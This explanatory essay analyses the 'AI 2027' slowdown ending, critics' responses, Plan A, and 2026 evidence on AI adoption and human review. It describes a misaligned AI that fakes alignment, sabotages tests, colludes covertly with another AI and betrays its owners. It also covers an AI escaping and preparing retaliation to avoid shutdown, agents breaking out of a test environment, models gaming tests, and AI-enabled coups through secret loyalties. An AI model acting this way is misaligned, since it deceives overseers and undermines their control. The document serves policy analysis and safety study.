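In June 2028 American and Chinese leaders hold a summit at which their AI advisers effectively steer both sides. Safer-4 strongly suspects that China's DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. The Americans offer a set of tests, which the Chinese run on their own computers, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, since it runs security in China's data centres, but the Chinese aren't convinced.

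In July DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without its owners' knowledge, perhaps by hiding coded phrases in its public writing. It admits that it is completely misaligned. It wants to accumulate power, computers and certain kinds of information, and considers the Chinese population an annoying obstacle. Safer-4 replies that its own alignment training succeeded, and that it will help its American masters fill the universe with colonies.

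The two systems soon agree on terms. DeepCent-2 cares little about the Earth and wants resources in space. Safer-4 represents the stronger side, so it gets most of space and can do almost anything it likes on Earth. DeepCent-2 would even help replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state in return for a few more per cent of the resources.

Neither system trusts the other, so they agree to design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that anyone who can align a superintelligence with a Spec can align one with a treaty. Both countries will gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. A country that breaks the treaty halfway through the replacement will have to fight Consensus-1 on its own new chips as well as the other country.

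A simplified example shows how this discourages cheating. Suppose military strength depends only on chips, each country has 100 units of them, and each has replaced 30. A country that breaks the treaty has 70 units on its side, against 30 of its own and 100 of the other country's. But in the story America is stronger. If it has 500 units to China's 100, roughly the ratio of their computing power the previous December, it can still win by cheating until the share it has replaced, p, satisfies

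500(1 − p) = 500p + 100

which gives p = 0.4. Until America has replaced 40 per cent of its chips, then, China has to rely on American goodwill. The countries can shorten this period by replacing the most important chips first.

The public sees only a decoy treaty, which gives both governments almost everything they want. DeepCent-2 tells its owners that the decoy is the whole agreement, while Safer-4 reports the real agreement to the White House. American leaders therefore know that China's AI has betrayed China, but the citizens of both countries don't.

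Kosoy had expected aligned AI systems to arrange deals that people couldn't manage on their own. This deal averts a war, but only one of the two AIs that make it is aligned. The other is a rogue AI that betrays the Chinese government and keeps a share of space for its own purposes. When pro-democracy protests spread through China around 2030, the government's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup follows, with the help of drones, and then elections. Chinese citizens may well prefer the result, but the two AIs planned it years in advance.

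America does well because its aligned AI has more computing power. If China had been the stronger side, the same bargaining method would have given its misaligned AI most of what it wanted.

### Comfort in 2029

By October 2028 machines are taking people's jobs, but the AI advises the government so well that people are happy to be replaced. The economy and tax revenue grow extremely fast. In 2029 robots are everywhere, and many diseases have cures. A basic income and foreign aid end poverty, even in developing countries.

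Everyone has enough, but inequality grows enormously. Some goods, such as Manhattan penthouses, can't become more plentiful, so the new billionaires and trillionaires price everyone else out. Even the richest of them rank below the few people who control the AI. Almost all government revenue will soon come from AI companies, and Kokotajlo and Lifland cite *The Intelligence Curse* in their notes here.

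Some people have makeshift government jobs, and others live on a generous basic income. Many spend their time consuming, while others turn to religion or reject consumerism. People can ask a superintelligent adviser on their phones what to do with their lives. Some suggest asking the AI what society should do, but others object that it could easily talk humanity into anything. The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system, which is mostly used against real crime. The AI is so good at public relations that it "smooths over a lot of possible dissent".

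Around 2030 countries join a world government called the United Nations but obviously under American control, and people begin to settle the solar system. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the long run to be very good for most people compared with what they hoped for in 2025, but this doesn't mean that those people will have any say in it.

### Two continuations

Throughout the 2028 election, the committee could have used the AI to take over the country, but it mostly left democracy alone. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think this arrangement could last. Ordinary people would normally be able to use cheap, powerful AI to investigate who runs their country. Once they understood how much power the committee had, they would demand it back. The committee would then have to give up control or actively undermine democracy to keep it. "AI 2027" treats both outcomes as plausible.

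The committee might give up its power if enough members want power to be widely shared. If some members plan to subvert democracy, others can tell Congress or the press. Congress couldn't do much against a united committee that commanded every AI in the government, industry and the army. But if the committee is split, neither faction can use the AI alone, and Congress has real influence. Members who don't want to defend the less democratic side in public might then agree to a compromise. Control could pass first to Congress and later to the public.

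The authors expect a larger group to be more likely to include a meaningful number of people who care about outsiders. If one powerful person in ten would fight for the interests of people outside the group, the chance that a group of ten has no such member is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The chance is about 12 per cent for a group of twenty and practically zero for the 535 members of Congress. This assumes that each seat is filled independently, but executives who have just negotiated their way onto the committee may be less public-spirited than average and may influence one another.

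The committee might instead lock in its power. Some members may be ambitious enough to try this and have no moral objection to it. They could expel the others, outvote them, or placate them with small concessions. People who broke the law on their way to the top might fear that a more open government would use superintelligent investigators to find out. The AI could also make a power grab unusually easy by forecasting which plans were almost certain to succeed. The committee might not even need violence, since it could keep holding elections and have the AI manipulate public opinion so that voters always wanted what the committee wanted.

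With a loyal robot army and AI civil servants, the committee would need nobody else's cooperation and, according to "AI 2027", could probably keep power indefinitely. In its summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project calls the outcome an "OpenBrain Committee Takeover", even though the committee uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world.

Kokotajlo and colleagues think the struggle would mostly be over in 2028. Safer-4 can foresee all these moves, so members would know early who was likely to win, much as a good chess player sees a loss coming and resigns long before checkmate. By 2030 every member probably knows whether the committee firmly holds power, but outsiders may not, because they would see the same elections, prosperity and basic income either way.

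This reasoning is weaker than the rest. Committee members can learn the forecast only by asking for it, and the other members can read their questions. Anyone who asks how to stay in power therefore warns the others and may give them a reason to act. This openness could start the struggle early, as AI 2027 predicts, or deter anyone from starting it. AI 2027's claim that the struggle would be over by 2028 also assumes that no later event, such as a death or a change of president, would upset the balance of power.

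Better rules could improve the odds. If developers can align AI with particular people, they can very likely align it with the law as well. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest training military AI to refuse to help with coups, and in a constitutional crisis either to follow its best interpretation of the law or to leave the matter to human soldiers. They also suggest giving many people access to the same political advice, and allowing the use of especially dangerous abilities only while many others are watching. These measures must be in place before anyone gains complete control of the AI, because that person could then remove them.

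### Three losses and their warning signs

In this ending, people can lose their understanding of the AI, democratic control over it, and their economic role. Successful alignment doesn't by itself restore any of these.

By April 2028, no one understands the AI, not even the committee. Its members can give orders and enjoy the results, but they can't check the reasoning behind the advice they receive. Christiano feared a world like this, in which people can't evaluate what machines do for them, but here the committee members are safe because Safer-4 is aligned with them.

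Democratic control begins to weaken in November 2027, when a small group takes charge of the merged project. This loss affects everyone outside the group, but it is the one people are most likely to reverse, since Congress and the public could regain control.

Almost everyone loses their economic role by about 2029 or soon after, and neither continuation brings it back. Citizens of a restored democracy could vote to share the wealth, but they couldn't enforce their demands by going on strike. In AI 2027's account of how power might return to the public, whistleblowers and elected representatives apply the pressure, and workers play no part.

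| Loss | Warning signs in the story | Why people might not act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the AI | The best models stop reasoning in readable English; weaker AI systems check stronger ones; AI writes most of the tests and safety arguments; developers need AI to explain their own project to them | The new models are more capable, and they pass the tests |
| Democratic control | The government merges rival companies; the best models stay secret for months; a small group decides whom the AI obeys; the public version has secret instructions; the army depends on robots that the same AI runs; candidates won't say exactly who controls it | There is a race with China, and elections still take place |
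| Economic role | Workers follow an AI's instructions step by step; both parties promise a basic income; growth soars while people lose their jobs; tax revenue comes mostly from AI companies; governments invent jobs | People are richer and mostly content |

The economic signs are the easiest to measure because governments already publish figures on jobs, wages and tax revenue, but these figures would look much the same whether or not people still controlled their government. The signs about democratic control are better evidence of who holds power, though the committee could keep many of them secret.

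Good test results are especially weak evidence that people understand the AI. In the summer of 2028, American and Chinese leaders each have a superintelligence that gives excellent advice, passes its tests and argues persuasively that it can be trusted. Only the American one is trustworthy, but neither side can tell this from its own evidence. The one important difference between the two sides is that the Americans had earlier spent several months working with models whose thoughts they could read. A decision to stop building such models would be a useful warning, because outsiders could learn of it while people could still object.

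The best test of whether the committee has locked in its power may be whether ordinary people's AI will tell them the truth about it. Kokotajlo and Lifland would count it as subverting democracy if the committee permanently denied people access to honest superintelligence to hide how much power the committee had. Citizens could check for this by asking their AI advisers who commands the army's robots or who can change the Spec, and comparing the answers with reports from whistleblowers and foreign investigators. In the story's 2029, the advisers on people's phones do their best to answer honestly, "except on certain topics", which Kokotajlo and colleagues don't specify.

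## 2025 and 2026: how critics and the authors judged that ending

Few critics of AI 2027 objected to the committee's power. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, observed in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that most critical responses disputed how soon superhuman AI would arrive. He also expected it later than 2027, but he preferred to discuss what would happen once it came. The problem in the slowdown ending would remain with a later date, since a committee could command a superintelligence in 2035 just as it could in 2028. The delay might make the problem easier, because other companies, other countries and the public would have longer to prepare.

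### Could the ending happen?

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, its researcher Max Harms called the takeover ending the only realistic one and wrote that the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He knew that the authors hadn't offered the slowdown ending as realistic, and he approved of exercises in hope, but he suspected that it was even less likely than they thought.

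One miracle is that Agent-4 stays in its data centre until OpenBrain shuts it down. Kokotajlo and his co-authors see no reason for it to escape. Harms answers that Agent-4 will have read AI 2027 and know that a committee may vote against it. He expects such a system to take control of its own machines, copy itself elsewhere and prepare some kind of retaliation in case anyone switches it off. It could then campaign for legal personhood, and a country such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might take it in for its services.

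In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Later that month, in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said the AI was probably just obsessed with scoring highly on the test. The incident therefore supports Harms on whether AI can escape, but is little evidence of whether it would plan ahead to avoid a shutdown.

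Harms also doubted that any company would have a lead to give up. He wrote that the main American developers were close together and that China might have caught up by August 2027. The size of the lead limits how long a developer can be careful. A company that slows to half its rival's pace loses a two-month lead in four months and a two-week lead in four weeks. OpenBrain's merger with its American competitors still leaves China as a rival. If both countries paused, Harms expected people who wanted faster progress to take the models and continue abroad. He thought only a worldwide moratorium was likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve.

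Harms approved of several things OpenBrain's researchers do, such as leaving the AI's written reasoning out of its training. But he warned that selecting hard for systems that seem safe is still a mistake, one that safety researchers call "the most forbidden technique". As Kokotajlo had told 80,000 Hours in September 2025, if researchers penalise an AI for every deceptive thought they detect, it also learns to deceive in ways they miss.

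Choosing among finished models has a similar effect. Suppose researchers try 100 training methods, and five produce an aligned model. All five pass the researchers' tests, which catch 90 per cent of the others. Nine or ten misaligned models also pass, so a passing model has only about a one in three chance of being aligned. If the tests catch 99 per cent, the chance rises to 84 per cent. Whether OpenBrain can trust Safer-2 depends on how good its tests are and on how many failed models came before it.

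Harms's remaining doubts were political. He couldn't see why Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously, because leaders used to managing people would ask for better oversight rather than a different kind of mind. He also found the calm 2028 election hard to believe. If the government were so deeply involved in AI, he expected Trump to seek a third term, which would either wreck the cooperation or end with Trump using the AI to get re-elected by any means.

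The authors could concede much of this. They had looked for the smallest change to the story that would plausibly end well, and a story worked out backwards from a good result will need some luck. Harms's objections make the ending seem less likely, but they don't show what a committee would do if it got an aligned superintelligence. On that point, he agreed with the authors that the division of power could go very badly even if everything else went well.

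### Could everyone else defend themselves?

Buterin attacked the assumption, shared by both endings of AI 2027, that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. Yet the story also has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in its buildings.

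Most of Buterin's essay is about the takeover ending, in which the AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases. He estimated that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, rapid testing threefold, and stronger immune systems by another factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut the spread by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5). A patient who would otherwise infect 15 others would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out.

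Buterin made similar arguments about computers and persuasion. An attacker who alone has an AI that finds flaws in software will win for a while, but once everyone has one, programmers can find the flaws before releasing a program. Likewise, people facing a superhuman persuader could have a slightly weaker AI on their side, running on their own device, to point out the tricks. Buterin thought politicians, civil servants and programmers needed such help first, since they would make the most urgent decisions.

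He thought a good chance of partial failure might deter an AI already in a comfortable position from attacking, but he didn't claim that people would win a war against a superintelligence. He also acknowledged that his list of defences has gaps, including against drones the size of mosquitoes.

Buterin's defences work only if local authorities run their own physical security and the leading AI can neither disable everyone's systems at once nor control what people read and hear. A government could break these conditions lawfully, whereas a rogue AI would need force or deception. In the slowdown ending, the same AI already runs the army's robots, the surveillance system and the advisers on people's phones. The defences would therefore have to be in place before the committee became strong, and nobody in the story builds them in time.

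He concluded that building one dominant AI and trusting it to be aligned is risky, because people would lose the means to resist it if something went wrong. He therefore saw more danger than many safety researchers did in opposing open models, which anyone can download, and in helping an American company beat China. Even if OpenBrain slowed down as it does in the story, he wrote, humanity's survival would still depend on a single mind staying aligned. His argument also applies to AI that obeys its owners, because people would have no means of resisting those owners.

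Kokotajlo was more doubtful about spreading the technology widely. He said in the 2025 interview that he could imagine a world with billions of small AI projects, but that the economics strongly favoured large data centres. Without international coordination, he expected one to five companies to run millions of copies of perhaps ten different AIs. He thought it more realistic to let everyone vote on the values of those few systems than to give everyone a system of their own.

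### Kokotajlo's own verdict

Some readers thought the slowdown ending was the outcome its authors wanted. In an interview with Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo called it "an incredibly terrifying path for humanity to follow" and said that humanity gets quite lucky in it. He meant that things could have gone badly wrong at every point.

He wanted to correct the misunderstanding because some people were following this path on purpose. By his account, most employees of AI companies expected to deal with alignment as they went along and saw no need to slow down. But a significant group thought alignment would be difficult and wanted their company to get far enough ahead to pause near the end. This is roughly OpenBrain's plan in the slowdown ending. It gives careful people a reason to race, and if several companies follow it, each has to race harder to gain the lead it would need to pause.

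Kokotajlo was also frightened of what would follow if alignment research succeeded. If developers learned to specify an AI's values and reliably train it to have them, he supposed that the chief executive would choose those values. Between one and 100 people might then decide the values that reshape the world. More research would reduce the danger along the way, but this second danger arises only once the research succeeds.

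### Three routes to a coup

Forethought, a research organisation, published a report in 2025 on how a small group could use AI to seize power. It describes three mechanisms: loyal AI can replace human staff, an AI can have secret loyalties, and a few people can have exclusive access to the most powerful AI abilities.

The first mechanism removes the need for many people to cooperate in a coup. Soldiers, clerks and engineers can refuse to take part or warn somebody. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If obedient machines do most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance rises to 82 per cent. Kokotajlo described the military version in the 2026 interview, saying that once superintelligences command a robot army, the police and the armed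 forces no longer hold the real power, and the AIs could win a civil war at home.

The committee's rules partly address this problem, since the President can't send the robots against the other members on his own authority. But no rule requires the robots to refuse an order from the whole committee, and there are no longer soldiers who might refuse it.

An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users or its country but favours somebody else when it matters. Kokotajlo's example was a president who secretly orders that the AIs be loyal to him in a constitutional crisis. The committee guards against secret loyalties better than against anything else, through shared logs, joint control of the Spec and, until Safer-3, AI reasoning that researchers can read. The public is worse off from the beginning, because it can't inspect the training and the version OpenBrain gives it contains secret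 instructions.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell an unintended bias from a planned one. Kokotajlo mentioned an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude advised people choosing between two jobs. Claude was more likely to recommend the better-paid job when the employer was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. The difference wasn't large, but a slight bias repeated in millions of conversations could affect an election.

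Exclusive access to an AI gives people an advantage even if the AI has no hidden purpose. They might get the best forecasts, the most persuasive arguments or the newest weapons while everyone else has older models. The rules stop one member from using such abilities without the others' knowledge, but the committee exists to restrict the strongest AI to a few people.

The gaps in these rules support Ryan Greenblatt's view that power grabs need measures of their own.

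### "AI 2040: Plan A"

Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) with five others. The AI Futures Project calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of" and thinks it is plausible enough to aim for. Scott Alexander describes the plan as a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the present course leads to a "really scary status quo". He wanted change to take many years, perhaps a decade, rather than one year.

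In this scenario AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 election, and the new president has five options.

| Plan | What the United States does | What goes wrong or could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| D | Lets companies automate AI research as fast as they can | People probably lose control of the AI, or a few people gain control of everyone |
| C | Slows down, but only as much as its lead over China allows | It gains a few months at most |
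| B | Does the same, and also sabotages Chinese AI | The conflict may escalate |
| S | Agrees with other countries to stop creating new AI | A later president may abandon the agreement |
| A | Agrees with China on slow and open development | The agreement may break down, or alignment may fail anyway |

Kokotajlo also calls Plan C "burn the lead", the phrase he had used for the slowdown ending. The path that ended well in AI 2027 is now one of the options he and his co-authors advise against.

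*Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the plan, describes it as basically an arms control deal in which the two countries would regulate the most advanced AI together, so that neither had to fear the other was cutting corners. Kokotajlo gives it four principles. Countries would forbid the runaway automation of AI research, so that progress continued at roughly its past speed. Developers would publish how they train their models. Several companies in several countries would reach similar abilities. If the deal broke down, countries would destroy the computing power they had built since signing it.

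The deal would let countries check each other's compliance instead of relying on trust. About 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. By the estimates in the interview, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. Centres that serve customers would keep their conversations private, while those that train new models would publish their records. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could check the results. To make the destruction of new chips credible, the United States and China could each hold a switch that disables the other's chips, or they could build in third countries, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

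The plan's main answer to secret loyalties is to publish information about how AIs are trained, which Kokotajlo compares to the list of ingredients on food. If somebody found that Claude favoured Anthropic, researchers and rival companies could look through its training and judge whether anyone had made it do so deliberately. He would accept independent auditors as a weaker substitute, but companies or governments might corrupt them, and they couldn't discuss what they saw with outsiders. If the government were the only auditor, people would wonder who was checking it.

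The plan reduces exclusive access by letting competitors catch up. Kokotajlo expected this to follow from the first two principles, since companies can't pull far ahead if they have to go slowly and publish their methods. He had moved closer to Buterin on this point, because he had found a way a treaty might counter the economics that favour a few giant projects.

He said "I don't think it's enough" when Rodriguez asked whether this would stop a president who wanted to be a dictator. A dozen chief executives and three presidents could still agree to share power among themselves, and loyal machines could still replace soldiers within each country. He promises only that power would be less concentrated than under the other plans he considered, not that it would be less concentrated than it is today.

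The authors' estimates of the chance that governments will do something like Plan A range from 5 to 20 per cent. Even if governments do, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent, and he compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Multiplying the figures gives a chance of about 4 to 17 per cent that governments follow such a plan and avoid catastrophe. The authors call their estimates guesses and disagree about them.

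### If the deal breaks down

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the plan could make things worse. In his view, years of slow progress would leave the world with far more computing power, so if the deal then collapsed, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than without a deal. Kokotajlo agrees that countries might by then have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power, so he wants them to be able to destroy it.

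How much this matters depends on how dangerous one thinks the present course is. Davidson argues that if extinction is already 99 per cent likely, a faster race can't add much risk. But if the risk is only 10 per cent, and a shortage of computing power would otherwise prevent a sudden intelligence explosion, a failed Plan A might cause the explosion it was designed to prevent. Someone who held that view would have little reason to accept a plan whose own author gives it a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. The case for Plan A depends on Kokotajlo's belief that, under present conditions, AI will more likely than not turn on people.

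### Slower, but still without jobs

Plan A deals with sudden seizures of power much more thoroughly than with the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues described. It pauses AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. Output is already growing by about 85 per cent a year in 2032 and 2033, and countries have to limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work. Everyone else lives on a citizens' dividend funded by what the machines produce.

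So most people lose their economic role here too, a few years later than in the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo accepts that governments would then have less reason to care about their citizens. He hopes the dividend will spread some power as well as money, and that honest AI advisers will help people notice when they are losing influence and act in time. Both would help, but neither would replace the leverage people have when they can strike.

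Some readers thought the problem remained. One wrote that even without superintelligence, ordinary competition could easily lead to gradual disempowerment or an extreme concentration of power, and wished the authors had spent more time on a world in which AI stops improving itself so quickly. Then there might be no crisis to bring the two governments together, while companies kept replacing people. By contrast, the blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, thought the authors' point also applied to gradual disempowerment, although they were mainly worried about an AI takeover. Extra years help if people use them to change their institutions, but companies can keep automating in the meantime.

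Plan S would protect people's economic role better, because companies could use only the AI that already exists. Kokotajlo sympathises with it and admits it would spare people much frightening social change. Even so, he expects existing models alone to transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did. He prefers Plan A because a ban has to last indefinitely, and a new president could end it before anyone had solved alignment.

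### Remedies that work against each other

In a July 2026 essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak described a more general difficulty, which is that central control of AI reduces some dangers but also concentrates power. OpenBrain's merger has both effects.

No number of groups with the strongest AI minimises both the risk of a catastrophic attack and the risk of a conspiracy to seize power. Suppose each group has a one in 1,000 chance each year of using its AI for such an attack. The yearly risk is about 0.3 per cent with three groups and about 26 per cent with 300. But a conspiracy becomes harder as the number grows, because three leaders can reach a secret agreement far more easily than 300 can.

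The conflict is milder if most attacks fail. Buterin expects good defences to make wide access fairly safe, even against engineered diseases. Kokotajlo agrees about most kinds of misuse, because defenders will usually have more money and better AI. He disagrees about biological weapons, because one successful attack may be enough however many others fail. Publishing research adds to this danger. One reader of Plan A worried that newly published methods could make old open models far more dangerous.

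Plan A therefore combines the two approaches. Governments control how fast anyone may train stronger AI, and many companies and countries share what already exists. But governments need strong tools to enforce such limits, and could misuse those tools. Kokotajlo suggested using audit programs that search a person's data for the answer to one permitted question, such as whether the person is a terrorist, and then delete themselves. Rodriguez asked what would stop a president who wanted to be a dictator from accessing the rest of the data. Kokotajlo answered that governments already collect much of this data, and that he was proposing limits on its use, not more collection.

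Reliable lie detectors appear in the scenario in the mid-2030s. Voters could demand that candidates take a test, but a ruler could also use the tests to find and remove potential whistleblowers. A ban might not stop a ruler from doing this, since a government could build the detectors in secret and would then be the only one to have them. Kokotajlo would rather let many independent companies in different countries make them, so that voters could insist on a test that the government didn't control.

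## 2025 and 2026: the warning signs set against the record

Audits and honest lie detectors help only if people use them while they can still change course. By early October 2026, some of the warning signs in the stories had appeared, but the most alarming had not.

| Story | Sign | Best evidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI scores well in ways nobody intended | Developers catch models cheating on tests | Seen |
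| Christiano | Measures improve while the real goal suffers | Users rate some misleading chats above average | Partly seen |
| Christiano | AI checks AI, and no human can check the result | At one firm, AI reviews more code than people do | Partly seen |
| Critch | Software makes most decisions at large companies | More large companies are expanding their use of AI agents | Partly seen |
| Critch | Slow, human-run companies lose business | Fast sellers win in a simulated market | Not seen in real markets |
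| Critch | Automated companies supply mainly one another | Small experiments, all serving human customers | Not seen |
| Critch | Whole workforces leave | No economy-wide loss of jobs to AI | Not seen |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI earns a growing share of national income | National accounts don't list it separately | Not measurable |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Voting stops changing outcomes | No agreed measure | Not measurable |
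| Drago and Laine | Companies stop hiring beginners | Fewer young workers in jobs exposed to AI | Partly seen |
| AI 2027 | AI does most AI research | Anthropic says Claude leads about a quarter of its own | Partly seen |
| AI 2027 | The government merges rival developers | Six separate companies signed a voluntary accord | Not seen |
| AI 2027 | The public's AI has secret instructions | Outsiders can't inspect the training | Not measurable |

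"Not seen" is a weak verdict where few people have looked.

### How much a sign proves

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a bad future, in which people lose the ability to steer their society, and an 80 per cent chance of a good one, in which they keep it and still use a great deal of AI. She then learns that companies are giving AI more work. She would expect this news with a probability of 0.9 in the bad future and 0.7 in the good one. By Bayes' rule, her new estimate is

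P(bad, given the sign) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 24%

The news has hardly changed her mind. A sign with a probability of 0.6 in the bad future and 0.1 in the good one would have raised her estimate much further:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

The strength of each sign as evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is about 1.3 for the first sign and 6 for the second. Most of the signs in these stories are of the weaker kind, because the stories begin with people adopting AI for good reasons, which they would also do in the good future.

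The weaker kind of warning sign is more useful when it is absent. If companies had given up on AI, her estimate would have dropped to about 8 per cent, because all of these stories depend on AI spreading.

How much several weak signs add up to depends on whether they are independent. Five independent signs like the first one would raise the estimate from 20 to about 47 per cent. But wider use of AI, less hiring of beginners and more code written by machines may all result from AI becoming more useful. If all five signs always appear together, they count as one and raise the estimate only to 24 per cent, the same as the first sign alone.

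These probabilities are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on. Two people could accept every measurement below and still disagree, because only one of them thinks a good future would look much the same at this stage.

### How much work companies have handed over

The broadest figures on companies' use of AI come from a survey that the U.S. Census Bureau repeats every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent of businesses were using AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and that between 20 and 23 per cent expected to be using it within six months.

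Some of the apparent doubling since early 2025, when about 9 per cent of firms planned to use AI within six months, comes from a change in the survey's wording. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, but since November 2025 it has asked about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

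Counting firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a supermarket chain. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was higher, at 32 per cent, because large firms use AI more. The second figure is more relevant to these stories, though it counts all of a company's employees even if only the marketing department uses AI.

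Neither figure shows who makes the decisions. A manager who asks a chatbot to shorten an email and a company whose software chooses its suppliers are both using AI. Surveys about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, come closer to Critch's story. The consultancy McKinsey asked companies whether they were scaling such agents, meaning they had moved beyond trials. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said yes, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 per cent.

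McKinsey's survey ran online from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. About 36 per cent of the respondents worked for the larger organisations, so the 40 per cent comes from roughly 600 people describing their own employers. Agents had spread furthest in IT, where 12 per cent of all respondents reported scaling them. They had spread least in manufacturing, at 3 per cent, though Critch's production web depends on automated factories.

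Only 37 per cent of respondents reported any effect of AI on earnings, the same share as the year before, according to ITPro. This counts somewhat against Critch's story, which requires companies that don't automate to fall behind. If most adopters see no effect on earnings, a company that waits may lose little for now. But competition could force adopters to pass their gains on to customers as lower prices. A company that refused to automate would then still suffer, even though nobody's profits had risen.

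AI developers have gone further than most companies. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work. Outsiders have reason to be cautious about the figure, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has an interest in showing that its product can do such work. AI 2027 would lead readers to expect a rise this steep, but so would many forecasts in which nothing goes wrong. It would be more worrying if the people in charge could no longer check the work.

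### More code than people can read

A mid-sized software company provides unusually detailed evidence on whether people keep checking. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product.

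*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and accounted for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use had not changed. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The study's more cautious estimate is that AI itself multiplied output by about 1.5.

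This is a good place to look for Christiano's problem, since management had turned a measure into a target. Developers could most easily have gamed it by splitting each change into several small ones, but the study by He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The number of new features and bug fixes also rose faster than the total, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The developers seem to have done more real work, though none of these checks measured the value of the extra code.

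The target did miss something else. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many changes in total as before, if the volume tripled and the share with written comments fell by almost half. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 per cent of the old volume to 32 per cent of a volume about three times as large. More of the reviews that people still did consisted of a click to approve.

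The company's shift away from human review resembles the way Critch's boards drop their check-ins. Pull requests written by AI took about 20 per cent longer than others to get from first human review to approval, and the company kept up by letting more work bypass its human reviewers. Critch's boards know that the results are getting worse for them, but at this company the share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, and neither did the share of quick follow-up fixes. AI reviewers may be good enough for much of the work.

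Those measures would not catch a design that becomes expensive to maintain two years later, and He and colleagues stress that they can't rule out such costs. They also studied only one company, which gave its staff unlimited AI tools and had plenty of new code, where AI helped most. In its older code the gain was small and statistically uncertain. They advise companies to set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance which changes don't need human review.

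Human review has also become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). The company compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part sets the pace. Critch explained the pressure on the last human-run company in a chain of suppliers the same way. Both software companies are under real pressure, but nobody has shown that either would be unable to slow down if reviewers found something seriously wrong.

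### Young workers and the share of wages

Drago and Laine expected AI to affect entry-level hiring first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this effect in payroll records from ADP that cover millions of American workers up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups had fallen by about 11 per cent since November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, while employment in the other three had grown by about 10 per cent. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

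This does not mean that AI has put 19 per cent of them out of work. A graduate who becomes a nurse instead of a programmer widens the gap without ever being unemployed, because she lowers one figure and raises the other. The three economists found no sign of widespread job losses, and experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap.

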